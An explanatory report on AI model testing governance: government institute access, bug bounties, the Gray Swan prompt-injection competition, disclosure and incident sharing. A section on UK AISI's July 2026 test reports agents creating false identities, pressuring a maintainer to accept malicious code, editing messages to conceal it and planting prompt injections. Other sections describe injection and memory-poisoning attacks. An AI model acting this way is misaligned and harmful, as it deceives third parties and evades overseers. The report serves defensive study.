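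Officials finished the framework in August and then began discussing the next steps, according to Stanciuc. In October, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for published criteria for trusted partners, because companies had no public standard for judging whether they were eligible. The order does not define "covered frontier model".

### CAISI loses its public role

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. The White House also had CAISI remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

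The halt was still in force in November, three months after officials finished the testing framework that was supposed to be the reason for it. Members of Congress had begun asking about the halt in August, according to the Associated Press.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Its first director of 2026, a former Anthropic researcher, served only days in April before the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

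In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Most of this reporting relies on unnamed officials, but several news organisations describe the same shift.

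Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please AI companies. Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both may be right, since an institute can gain the president's attention and lose its freedom to contradict him. Politics also affected the earlier arrangement, as the dismissal in April showed. Publishing findings would offer some protection, because an official who wanted to change one would have to do so in view of the model's developer and other experts.

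OpenAI has repeatedly asked for CAISI to have more resources. It may sincerely value the tests, and it may also prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could delay a launch. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testers are for if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the year. One answer to Koepke is that an auditor hired by a company depends on that company for business and probably has no access to classified information about threats.

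### Washington asks to test first

UK AISI's access to new models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet Anthropic had given UK AISI early access to Mythos Preview that spring, so the policy was either recent or not strictly applied.

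Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British testers, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes.

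The restriction lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The public had been using those models for nearly three weeks by the time UK AISI regained its access. UK AISI could presumably have tested the public versions like any other customer, but without the helpful-only models and disabled filters that make its tests so productive.

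Having the Americans test first is defensible. If a model could help people break into government computers, the government of the country where it was built has a good claim to know early. But the two institutes could test at the same time, as they did with Anthropic's classifiers. Separate teams may notice different flaws, and each can check the other's results.

Joint work is also becoming easier because institutes share tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect. A shared tool makes results easier to compare and saves smaller institutes a lot of work. But institutes may also copy each other's test designs, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

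Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest, among other things, that it help British testing firms grow and help define what the government requires when it buys their services. This would give the country more testers, but UK AISI would have an interest in the success of particular firms. It might criticise a British company's work less freely than it can now criticise an American model.

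### UK AISI's agents on the live internet

Government testers can also cause accidents like Irregular's. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking test 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

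In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged this, the agent edited its earlier messages and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

Agents also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Others planted prompt injections for automated systems to read. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. It also left account details, which agents in later runs found and used.

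None of the agents escaped from a sealed environment, as Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) points out. UK AISI had given them internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It isolated the agents from its other systems, but this protected UK AISI much better than it protected strangers on the internet, including the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

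UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, after an agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off an alert. The team contained the incident about an hour later. That was a good response time, but the tests had started three days earlier, and the reuse of accounts shows that some of the activity had continued from one run to the next. Monitoring the agents themselves might have caught it sooner.

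Problems occurred in about 8% of the runs. At that rate, ten runs chosen at random would have had a better than even chance of including at least one with a problem. Anthropic had six bad runs among 141,006. The tests are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that unsupervised internet access with the filters off was a much larger risk than a rare fault in the set-up.

UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. It reported no serious harm, though some actions had limited real-world effects. It could not be sure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Their belief affects how to interpret the deception, but the maintainer would have received the same malicious code either way.

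After pausing its riskiest hacking tests, UK AISI tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped. By 1 October, UK AISI could resume most of its testing, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 23 October, it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. UK AISI's changes resemble the practices that Anthropic now asks of private testers. A developer has good reason to apply the same rules to both government and private testers, since an agent without safeguards is as dangerous in a government laboratory as in a private one.

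### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for the attacker to find.

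GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which must be one of its faster runs. UK AISI had expected it to take much longer for a model to beat its tests.

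The result alone does not show that a criminal could rob a real company for $168. The models had no safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody watching it. A standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

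Other conditions made the test harder than real life. Many real networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy, and a human expert could steer the model or give it better tools. UK AISI therefore treats its result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. Even so, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

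Haigh still used the result to press organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they can't monitor or update. He admitted that the advice was not new, but organisations that had been putting off this work now had a specific reason to do it, which they would not have had if UK AISI had shared the result only with OpenAI.

### Voluntary and compulsory testing

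The best argument for voluntary testing is the quality of the access it has given testers. A law could require OpenAI to hand over a model, but it would be hard to write a law that made the company's engineers build special configurations and meet the testers every week. A company that expected punishment might also do only what its lawyers advised. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow innovation, whoever ran it.

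Voluntary access is also easy to lose. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and it lost access to new ones because of a request from a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service says that in the American scheme, major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Developers declining to take part matters particularly for misuse, since criminals can use models from whichever company refuses to be tested.

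The American scheme is also less voluntary than it looks. The order rules out compulsory licences, but in June, the month the president signed it, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could reasonably worry that sharing a bad result will lead to another such demand, and might then share less or test less thoroughly before the government's tests. A published legal standard could reduce that worry by setting out in advance what a bad result would lead to.

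A reasonable compromise would be to require developers by law to give the institutes a minimum of access before release, and to leave deeper cooperation to agreements. The minimum would have to include a version of the model without safeguards, because testing only the finished product can miss what the model would do after a jailbreak. Legislators would also have to fund the testing. CAISI could hardly test every new model from every major developer properly on $10 million a year, and compulsory tests that nobody has time to do well would mostly cause delay.

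### Secrecy and outside checks

Some secrecy is necessary. If officials published their benchmark, developers could train models to score below the threshold without making them less dangerous, and the questions might reveal what the intelligence agencies know. Publishing the details of an unfixed jailbreak would be worse. But the government can keep the questions secret and still tell the public which models it tested, under what conditions, and the general results. UK AISI did roughly this with Zero Energy, and also disclosed the mistakes in its own set-up.

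The Federation of American Scientists worries mainly about errors in the secret process, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not take developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

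This would probably catch some technical mistakes, and it seems much better than having no outside check. These centres would be independent of the developers but only partly independent of the government, because they already work for the same security agencies and may hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is wrong. An assessor who also reported to Congress, in a classified session if necessary, would be harder for the agencies to ignore.

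The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding details of models and threats could become a target for attackers. Adding more assessors would put that material in more places, so the agencies would have to limit what each assessor received.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, which should be possible without revealing anything about the benchmark. A separate part of the order requires agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. With published criteria, a rural hospital could find out whether it might qualify as a trusted partner and what it would have to do first.

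## Independent researchers, bug bounties and public competitions

Anyone with an account can test a released model, while a government institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased one. Aim Labs, for example, found EchoLeak without a request from Microsoft. Independent researchers usually lack the helpful-only models and exemptions from account bans that institutes get, so when they succeed, an ordinary attacker probably could too. They have no guarantee of payment or even a useful reply.

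### What companies pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded reports of 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a single year across all its products. Researchers have earned much less for AI flaws. Google had paid a little over $430,000 for them by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

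Most programmes separate security flaws, such as a leak of another customer's data, from bad answers. Anthropic limits its security bounty to infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks to a different address. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* rewards prompt injection only if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker. Google excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues from its AI programme, but Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists rewards for "rogue actions" and stolen data. Google therefore seems to base its rewards on the damage an attack does rather than the technique used.

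In March 2026, OpenAI added a safety bounty for hijacked agents and other abuse that might not count as a security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also run private bounties for universal jailbreaks (OpenAI announcement, 2026; Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). The table gives the latest published terms, which for Google date from October 2025.

| Programme | What it mainly covers | Highest payment | What it leaves out |
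|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Abuse and safety issues, which go to the safety bounty |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, ways round account bans | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Testers without OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic, security | Infrastructure and code | The policy gives none | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false answers |
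| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks, and testers without Anthropic's approval |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions and theft of data | $30,000 with bonuses | Prompt injection as such, jailbreaks, alignment issues |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws that affect other users | $30,000 | Harmful content, leaked operating instructions |

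OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to DIGIT. Under the new rates that OpenAI announced in November 2026, its top bug bounty payout is $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That figure is an illustration, and no one has received it, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Under the old rates, the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

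Typical rewards are much smaller than the maximum. In its first year of paying for reports of generative AI flaws, Google received over 140 and paid a little more than $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to make a change. The payout averaged roughly $360 per report, or $2,100 for each one that led to a change.

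Some bug bounty terms give researchers who want to earn a living little reason to study the places where one company's product meets another's. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so they first have to work out which company is responsible for the failure, which is often difficult from outside. If another company has to make the repair, Anthropic will coordinate with it, but the researcher then gets $100, at Anthropic's discretion.

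### Why most bounties exclude jailbreaks

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues were not discrete bugs it could fix directly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google gave three other reasons why paying for jailbreaks is difficult. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, in which case no budget could pay for them all.

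The private bounties avoid most of these problems by setting a fixed test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a tester had to find one prompt that, in a fresh chat, made the model answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. Anthropic also gives accepted testers a set of questions, and grades the answers for detail and accuracy. Neither company has to argue about whether merely rude output counts as a failure. However, these bounties cover only one kind of harm and are open to only a few vetted people.

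Rewards for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its first programme of this kind, then $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and now offers $35,000. OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. These rewards are a limited guide to the cost of an attack, because an unclaimed bounty shows only that winning it would cost the people who applied more than it pays. A criminal may be cleverer, or may value the jailbreak at far more than $50,000.

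The rewards also look less generous once a tester allows for failure. Someone with a 10% chance of winning $35,000 for 100 hours of work would earn $35 an hour on average. If only the first winner gets paid, as with OpenAI's top reward for GPT-5.5, each extra competitor lowers that average. People presumably take part partly for reputation or enjoyment.

### What a bounty cannot buy

A public bounty attracts people whom a company would not have thought to hire, and they bring habits from different fields. The company can't direct what they look at, so the dull parts of a product may get no attention. Participants also don't get the design details that helped CAISI and UK AISI find complex flaws. Anthropic's jailbreak programme partly makes up for this by giving participants free access to a copy of the company's latest protected model.

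Companies may also exclude from their bounties the product where a flaw would matter most. Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers personal accounts, but the EchoLeak flaw was in the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a one-month bounty for that version, open only to participants in a live hacking event. Microsoft sometimes pays for findings outside its listed programmes, so a researcher who found a similar flaw might still be paid.

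Reading the reports takes work too, and AI has made it easier to write bad ones. According to Clubic, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 because of unreliable reports, many of them written by AI. Anthropic reserves the right to close reports from automated scanners or AI if the sender hasn't checked them. OpenAI instead pays a 15% bonus for a reliable demonstration. Paying extra for proof seems the better approach for a rich company, but a volunteer project can't afford it.

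Failures that occur only sometimes cause the most trouble. Google's staff say that when they can't reproduce a reported failure, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure happens once in a hundred attempts. OpenAI's safety bounty avoids this problem by requiring a prompt injection to work at least half the time. The attack that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would have only just qualified. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, though a scammer who sent it to 1,000 people with vulnerable assistants could expect it to work on 100 of them.

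### The Gray Swan competition

In a competition, many people test the same targets over a few weeks. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran one on prompt injection, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers, with a prize pool of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

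Each participant saw a conversation between a user and an agent, and could insert text in one place the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a particular harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI model scored the reply. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. The final results leave out a pilot round that used four of the scenarios.

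Success rates differed widely between models. Dziemian and colleagues state these five, which include the highest and the lowest:

| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 8.5% | 12 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 4.8% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.3% | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 200 |

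More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 got similar scores on a hard science test but had very different failure rates, and the correlation across all the models was so weak that it could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate on every model, which is discouraging for the argument about making attacks harder. If the participants were using up the available attacks, they had not got far by the end.

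Hundreds of people took part, but the 50 most active did about 88% of the work. The four most widely applicable families of attacks each came entirely from a different person. A competition may therefore mainly be useful for finding a few exceptional people, whom a company cannot easily identify from job applications.

### Attacks that worked on other models

After the competition, Gray Swan replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The reverse was rare, and none of the attacks collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios against nine models.

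CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit a shared weakness in how many models follow instructions. If so, competitors need to know about attacks on the strongest model more urgently than its own developer does. But Gray Swan gave each partner laboratory only the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. Google would not have received the attacks on Opus 4.5, though many of them probably worked on Gemini.

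CAISI and UK AISI received all the data, so they could in principle warn the others. CAISI planned to use the data to improve its tests and to advise on later competitions. Gray Swan also offers to run the full set of attacks against a model on request. This seems a sensible compromise, since a developer can find out how vulnerable its model is without obtaining working attacks on a rival's.

### What the competition cannot show

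Dziemian and colleagues call these percentages an upper bound on how often real attacks limited to one turn would succeed, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would often have to guess both. Gray Swan had also asked for the developers' extra filters to be off.

The official failure rates may understate the risk, because an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done. A bank transfer is harmful even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Counting every harmful action, hidden or not, roughly doubles Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate, to about 16% of attempts, and raises Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to about 2%. An attacker could also spend months on one target, or adapt to the agent's replies over several turns, which the rules did not allow.

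Comparisons between models also need care. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Gray Swan tested each attack only once per model, and many successful attacks failed when it repeated them on the same model. Participants could switch targets whenever they liked.

Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so they could hardly have favored Claude. Still, a company that helps design a test may be better prepared for it. It would be useful to see whether the ranking holds in a competition that no developer helped plan.

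Later rounds can fix some of this. Gray Swan ran the competition again in early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injection against agents as companies deploy them. Its results should be closer to what customers face.

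### Exercises open to the public

The people who enter hacking competitions are good at attacks but may not notice when an AI system's advice is wrong for a particular country or culture. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024 that recruited more widely. The non-profit Humane Intelligence organised all three with public bodies.

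In September and October 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online exercise with NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The spoiler task, though low-stakes, is a decent test of whether a company can make a general model follow a rule that matters only in its own product.

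The second exercise was held in person at a security conference that October. The organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers and split them into two teams. The teams attacked office software from four companies that had volunteered, and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for testers. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. It produced data for new benchmarks, which Singapore's government is developing further.

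Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises make up for two weaknesses of company red teams, whose members are too similar in background and test for harms that the company itself has defined. They also argue that the exercises help small firms that cannot afford a red team. These are good arguments, but the paper reports no failure rates and no comparison with what a company's own testers found, so it is better evidence that the public will take part than that they will find problems experts miss.

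### From discovery to publication

A bounty or a competition has rules for what happens to a finding. A researcher who finds a flaw independently has to arrange this with the company, and the usual method is coordinated disclosure:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw, without taking more data than the proof requires.
2. They report it privately, with steps that reproduce it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days.
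3. The company decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should repair it.
4. Someone tells other companies whose products have the same flaw.
5. The company repairs it, and the researcher may check the repair.
6. The researcher and the company publish at an agreed time.

When a researcher publishes a flaw in ordinary software, customers learn that they need to install a new version. An AI company may have fixed the flaw by changing a filter or retraining a model on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install and usually can't check the repair. The repair may also only make the attack succeed less often, in which case it is unclear when the fifth step is finished and the researcher may publish.

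The fourth step is the weakest for AI. If two products contain the same faulty component, its maker can often warn both. But models seem to share a tendency to obey persuasive text because developers train them in similar ways, and no single supplier is responsible for that weakness. The researcher may be the only person who knows that an attack works on six companies' models, and would have to report it to each company separately, under different rules.

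CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known software flaws, works for some AI flaws. EchoLeak has an entry because it was a flaw in one product and its effect was clear. An attack that works some of the time on nine models is harder to catalogue, because it could count as one flaw or nine, and an entry that names a model may be out of date after the next round of training.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Companies have adopted parts of the second proposal. OpenAI's safety bounty covers problems that its security bounty did not, and Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But researchers still have to deal with each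 company separately.

Anthropic's promise is also in its public security policy, which doesn't cover jailbreaks. Testers in its private jailbreak bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Read literally, this rule would stop a tester from warning OpenAI that the same jailbreak works on ChatGPT. OpenAI's biology bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement too. It makes sense to keep jailbreaks related to biological weapons from the public, but an exception for other developers and government institutes would do these companies little harm.

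### A flaw that OpenAI first turned down

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that hidden instructions in a web page or document could plant false entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security issue. Rehberger then built a stronger demonstration, described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory* (2024), in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send an attacker everything the user typed, including in later conversations.

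OpenAI released a new version of the app in September 2024 that stopped the leak, and Rehberger published his account that month. OpenAI had fixed the same leak in the web version of ChatGPT in December 2023, but not in the app. Even after the app was fixed, hidden instructions could still write to the memory, which was what had made the theft possible.

OpenAI's categorisation of the first report determined what happened to it. Any programme that separates safety from security carries this risk, because a flaw can look like a bad answer until somebody finds a way to profit from it. OpenAI's staff can now move reports between its two bounties, which should help.

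Companies sometimes decline a whole class of reports in advance. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2026, this is the responsibility of the user who turns the mode on and doesn't count as a flaw. That is defensible for expert users who want speed, but a user who has never read the policy may not know they have accepted the risk. An outside researcher who thinks the default should be safer can only try to persuade the company or the public.

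### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's system can look like a crime, and it usually breaks the terms of service. Companies therefore publish a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Anthropic's covers researchers who act in good faith, avoid other people's data and accounts, and do not demand money for keeping quiet. Anthropic alone decides who meets these conditions. It also asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until it gives written permission, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it.

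Google is less restrictive. It pays researchers only if they give reasonable notice, but says it does not try to control what they publish.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. An agent may visit a shop's website or use a connector made by another firm, and OpenAI tells testers to obey those firms' terms as well. A company also can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring a case. It isn't clear that Anthropic's safe harbour protects a person who emails the company a jailbreak, since the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope.

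Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI researchers need protection from account bans as well as from lawsuits. Either can end a study, and good monitoring makes bans more likely, because someone testing for jailbreaks behaves much like someone who wants to use them. Anthropic gives approved testers in its jailbreak bounty a separate route to the model for this work, but researchers who haven't applied or were turned down don't have this access.

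### Whether to publish an attack

Publishing an attack can give it to people who could not have developed it themselves. With AI systems, this may happen before anyone has a complete fix. Judging by the Gray Swan results, an attack that works on the strongest model probably works on weaker ones too, which makes the problem worse. If a researcher waits to publish until Anthropic has fixed Claude, the people most at risk may be another company's customers.

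Keeping flaws secret also has drawbacks. A company that buys an AI agent can limit what the agent may open or send, but only if it knows there is a reason to. Some vendors also act faster when customers complain.

The choice between warning companies privately and publishing a flaw depends on how many companies would fix it and how many criminals would use it. Suppose ten products share a flaw and one criminal knows about it. If private warnings lead three of the companies to repair it within a month, seven products remain exposed to that criminal. If publication leads eight companies to repair it, only two products remain exposed, but to every criminal who has read the report. Publication is then safer only if no more than three criminals use the flaw. A researcher might accept that risk for a flaw that companies can fix quickly, but it looks like a bad choice for a prompt that anyone can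 copy and that retraining will only partly block.

A researcher can warn about an attack without publishing the prompt. Dziemian and colleagues described the most widely effective attacks only in general terms, which is enough for a deployer to see that its agent needs fewer permissions. Researchers should probably do this by default and send the working attack privately to every developer it affects. If a vendor refuses to act, the researcher can publish enough detail for customers to test their own systems. Jailbreaks that help with biological weapons are different, because a single malicious reader could do enormous harm.

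Flaws in openly available models are harder to fix, because people run their own copies and the developer can't repair them all. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen after checking that none worked on any of the closed models. Other researchers can study the attacks, and anyone who runs Qwen can use them to test their own product. Criminals can also use them against people who run Qwen and don't know the attacks exist.

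## Sharing threat and incident information between companies and agencies

A researcher who finds an attack that works on several developers' models usually has to contact each developer separately. Companies and agencies share warnings through their own channels, so that the first organisation attacked can help protect the rest. These channels work better for flaws in ordinary software than for jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents that exceed their limits.

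### What defenders share

The last column of the table gives rough estimates.

| Information | Example | Who can act on it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of attack | The address that sent a malicious email, or the hidden text inside it | Anyone who runs a filter | Hours or days, because the attacker can change it |
| Abusive account | Payment details and a pattern of requests | Other developers whose models the same person may try | Days or weeks |
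| Flaw | A jailbreak, or a bug in a connector | Whoever can repair the product | Until everyone affected has repaired it |
| Incident report | A timeline, the agent's transcript and the safeguard that failed | Anyone who runs a similar system | Months or years |

A filter can start blocking a shared list of malicious internet addresses within seconds. A list of the exact hidden instructions used to attack AI assistants soon stops working, because attackers can reword them. A description of the attack method stays useful longer, but engineers have to turn it into a filter or training examples before it protects anyone.

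Suppose a criminal attacks 20 companies, two a day for ten days. A warning that reaches the others at the end of the second day can protect up to 16 companies. If lawyers take another six days to approve the warning, it can protect at most four. If the criminal automates the attack and hits all 20 on the first day, the warning can help only against later attacks.

Security organisations commonly label what they share using the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Amber information may go to others in the recipient's organisation, and sometimes to its clients, if they need it. Green information may circulate in the wider security community, and anyone may see information marked clear. A working jailbreak needs a strict label to keep it from criminals, but too strict a label can also keep it from the engineers who would fix the problem.

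The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after an incident. Response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The distinction matters because a company can report an incident to the government on time without any other company learning how to prevent the next one.

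### The CISA playbook

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. CISA wrote it with companies and with American and foreign agencies, through a partnership called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The playbook tells organisations that supply, develop or use AI how to report incidents and flaws in AI systems, and explains what CISA may do with a report. Companies don't have to report anything, and CISA doesn't have to act on the reports it receives.

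CISA can't repair a company's model, so it can probably help most by connecting reports from different victims and warning others. In Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Tatyana Bolton, who runs an industry coalition for the security of industrial equipment, says threat reports in general let the government spot campaigns that cross several industries, and let CISA and the FBI warn potential victims before an attack reaches them.

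To help another company, a report about an AI system needs to include the version of the model that failed, the text the attacker supplied, how often the attack worked and the tools the agent had. An ordinary security report lacks these details. The success rate matters because a few failed attempts don't show that a product is safe.

CISA prepared the playbook with two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through how they would handle an imaginary attack. Microsoft and Scale AI hosted them, and about 150 specialists took part. The first lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop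 Exercise Series*.

An exercise like this can show that two organisations don't know whom to call. It is a weaker test of how quickly they would share bad news when real customers and lawyers are involved. The exercises also concentrated on attacks against AI systems. The working definition that NIST shares with the playbook treats the AI as the victim or target (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST presentation). That definition doesn't cover an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company.

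### Sharing between developers

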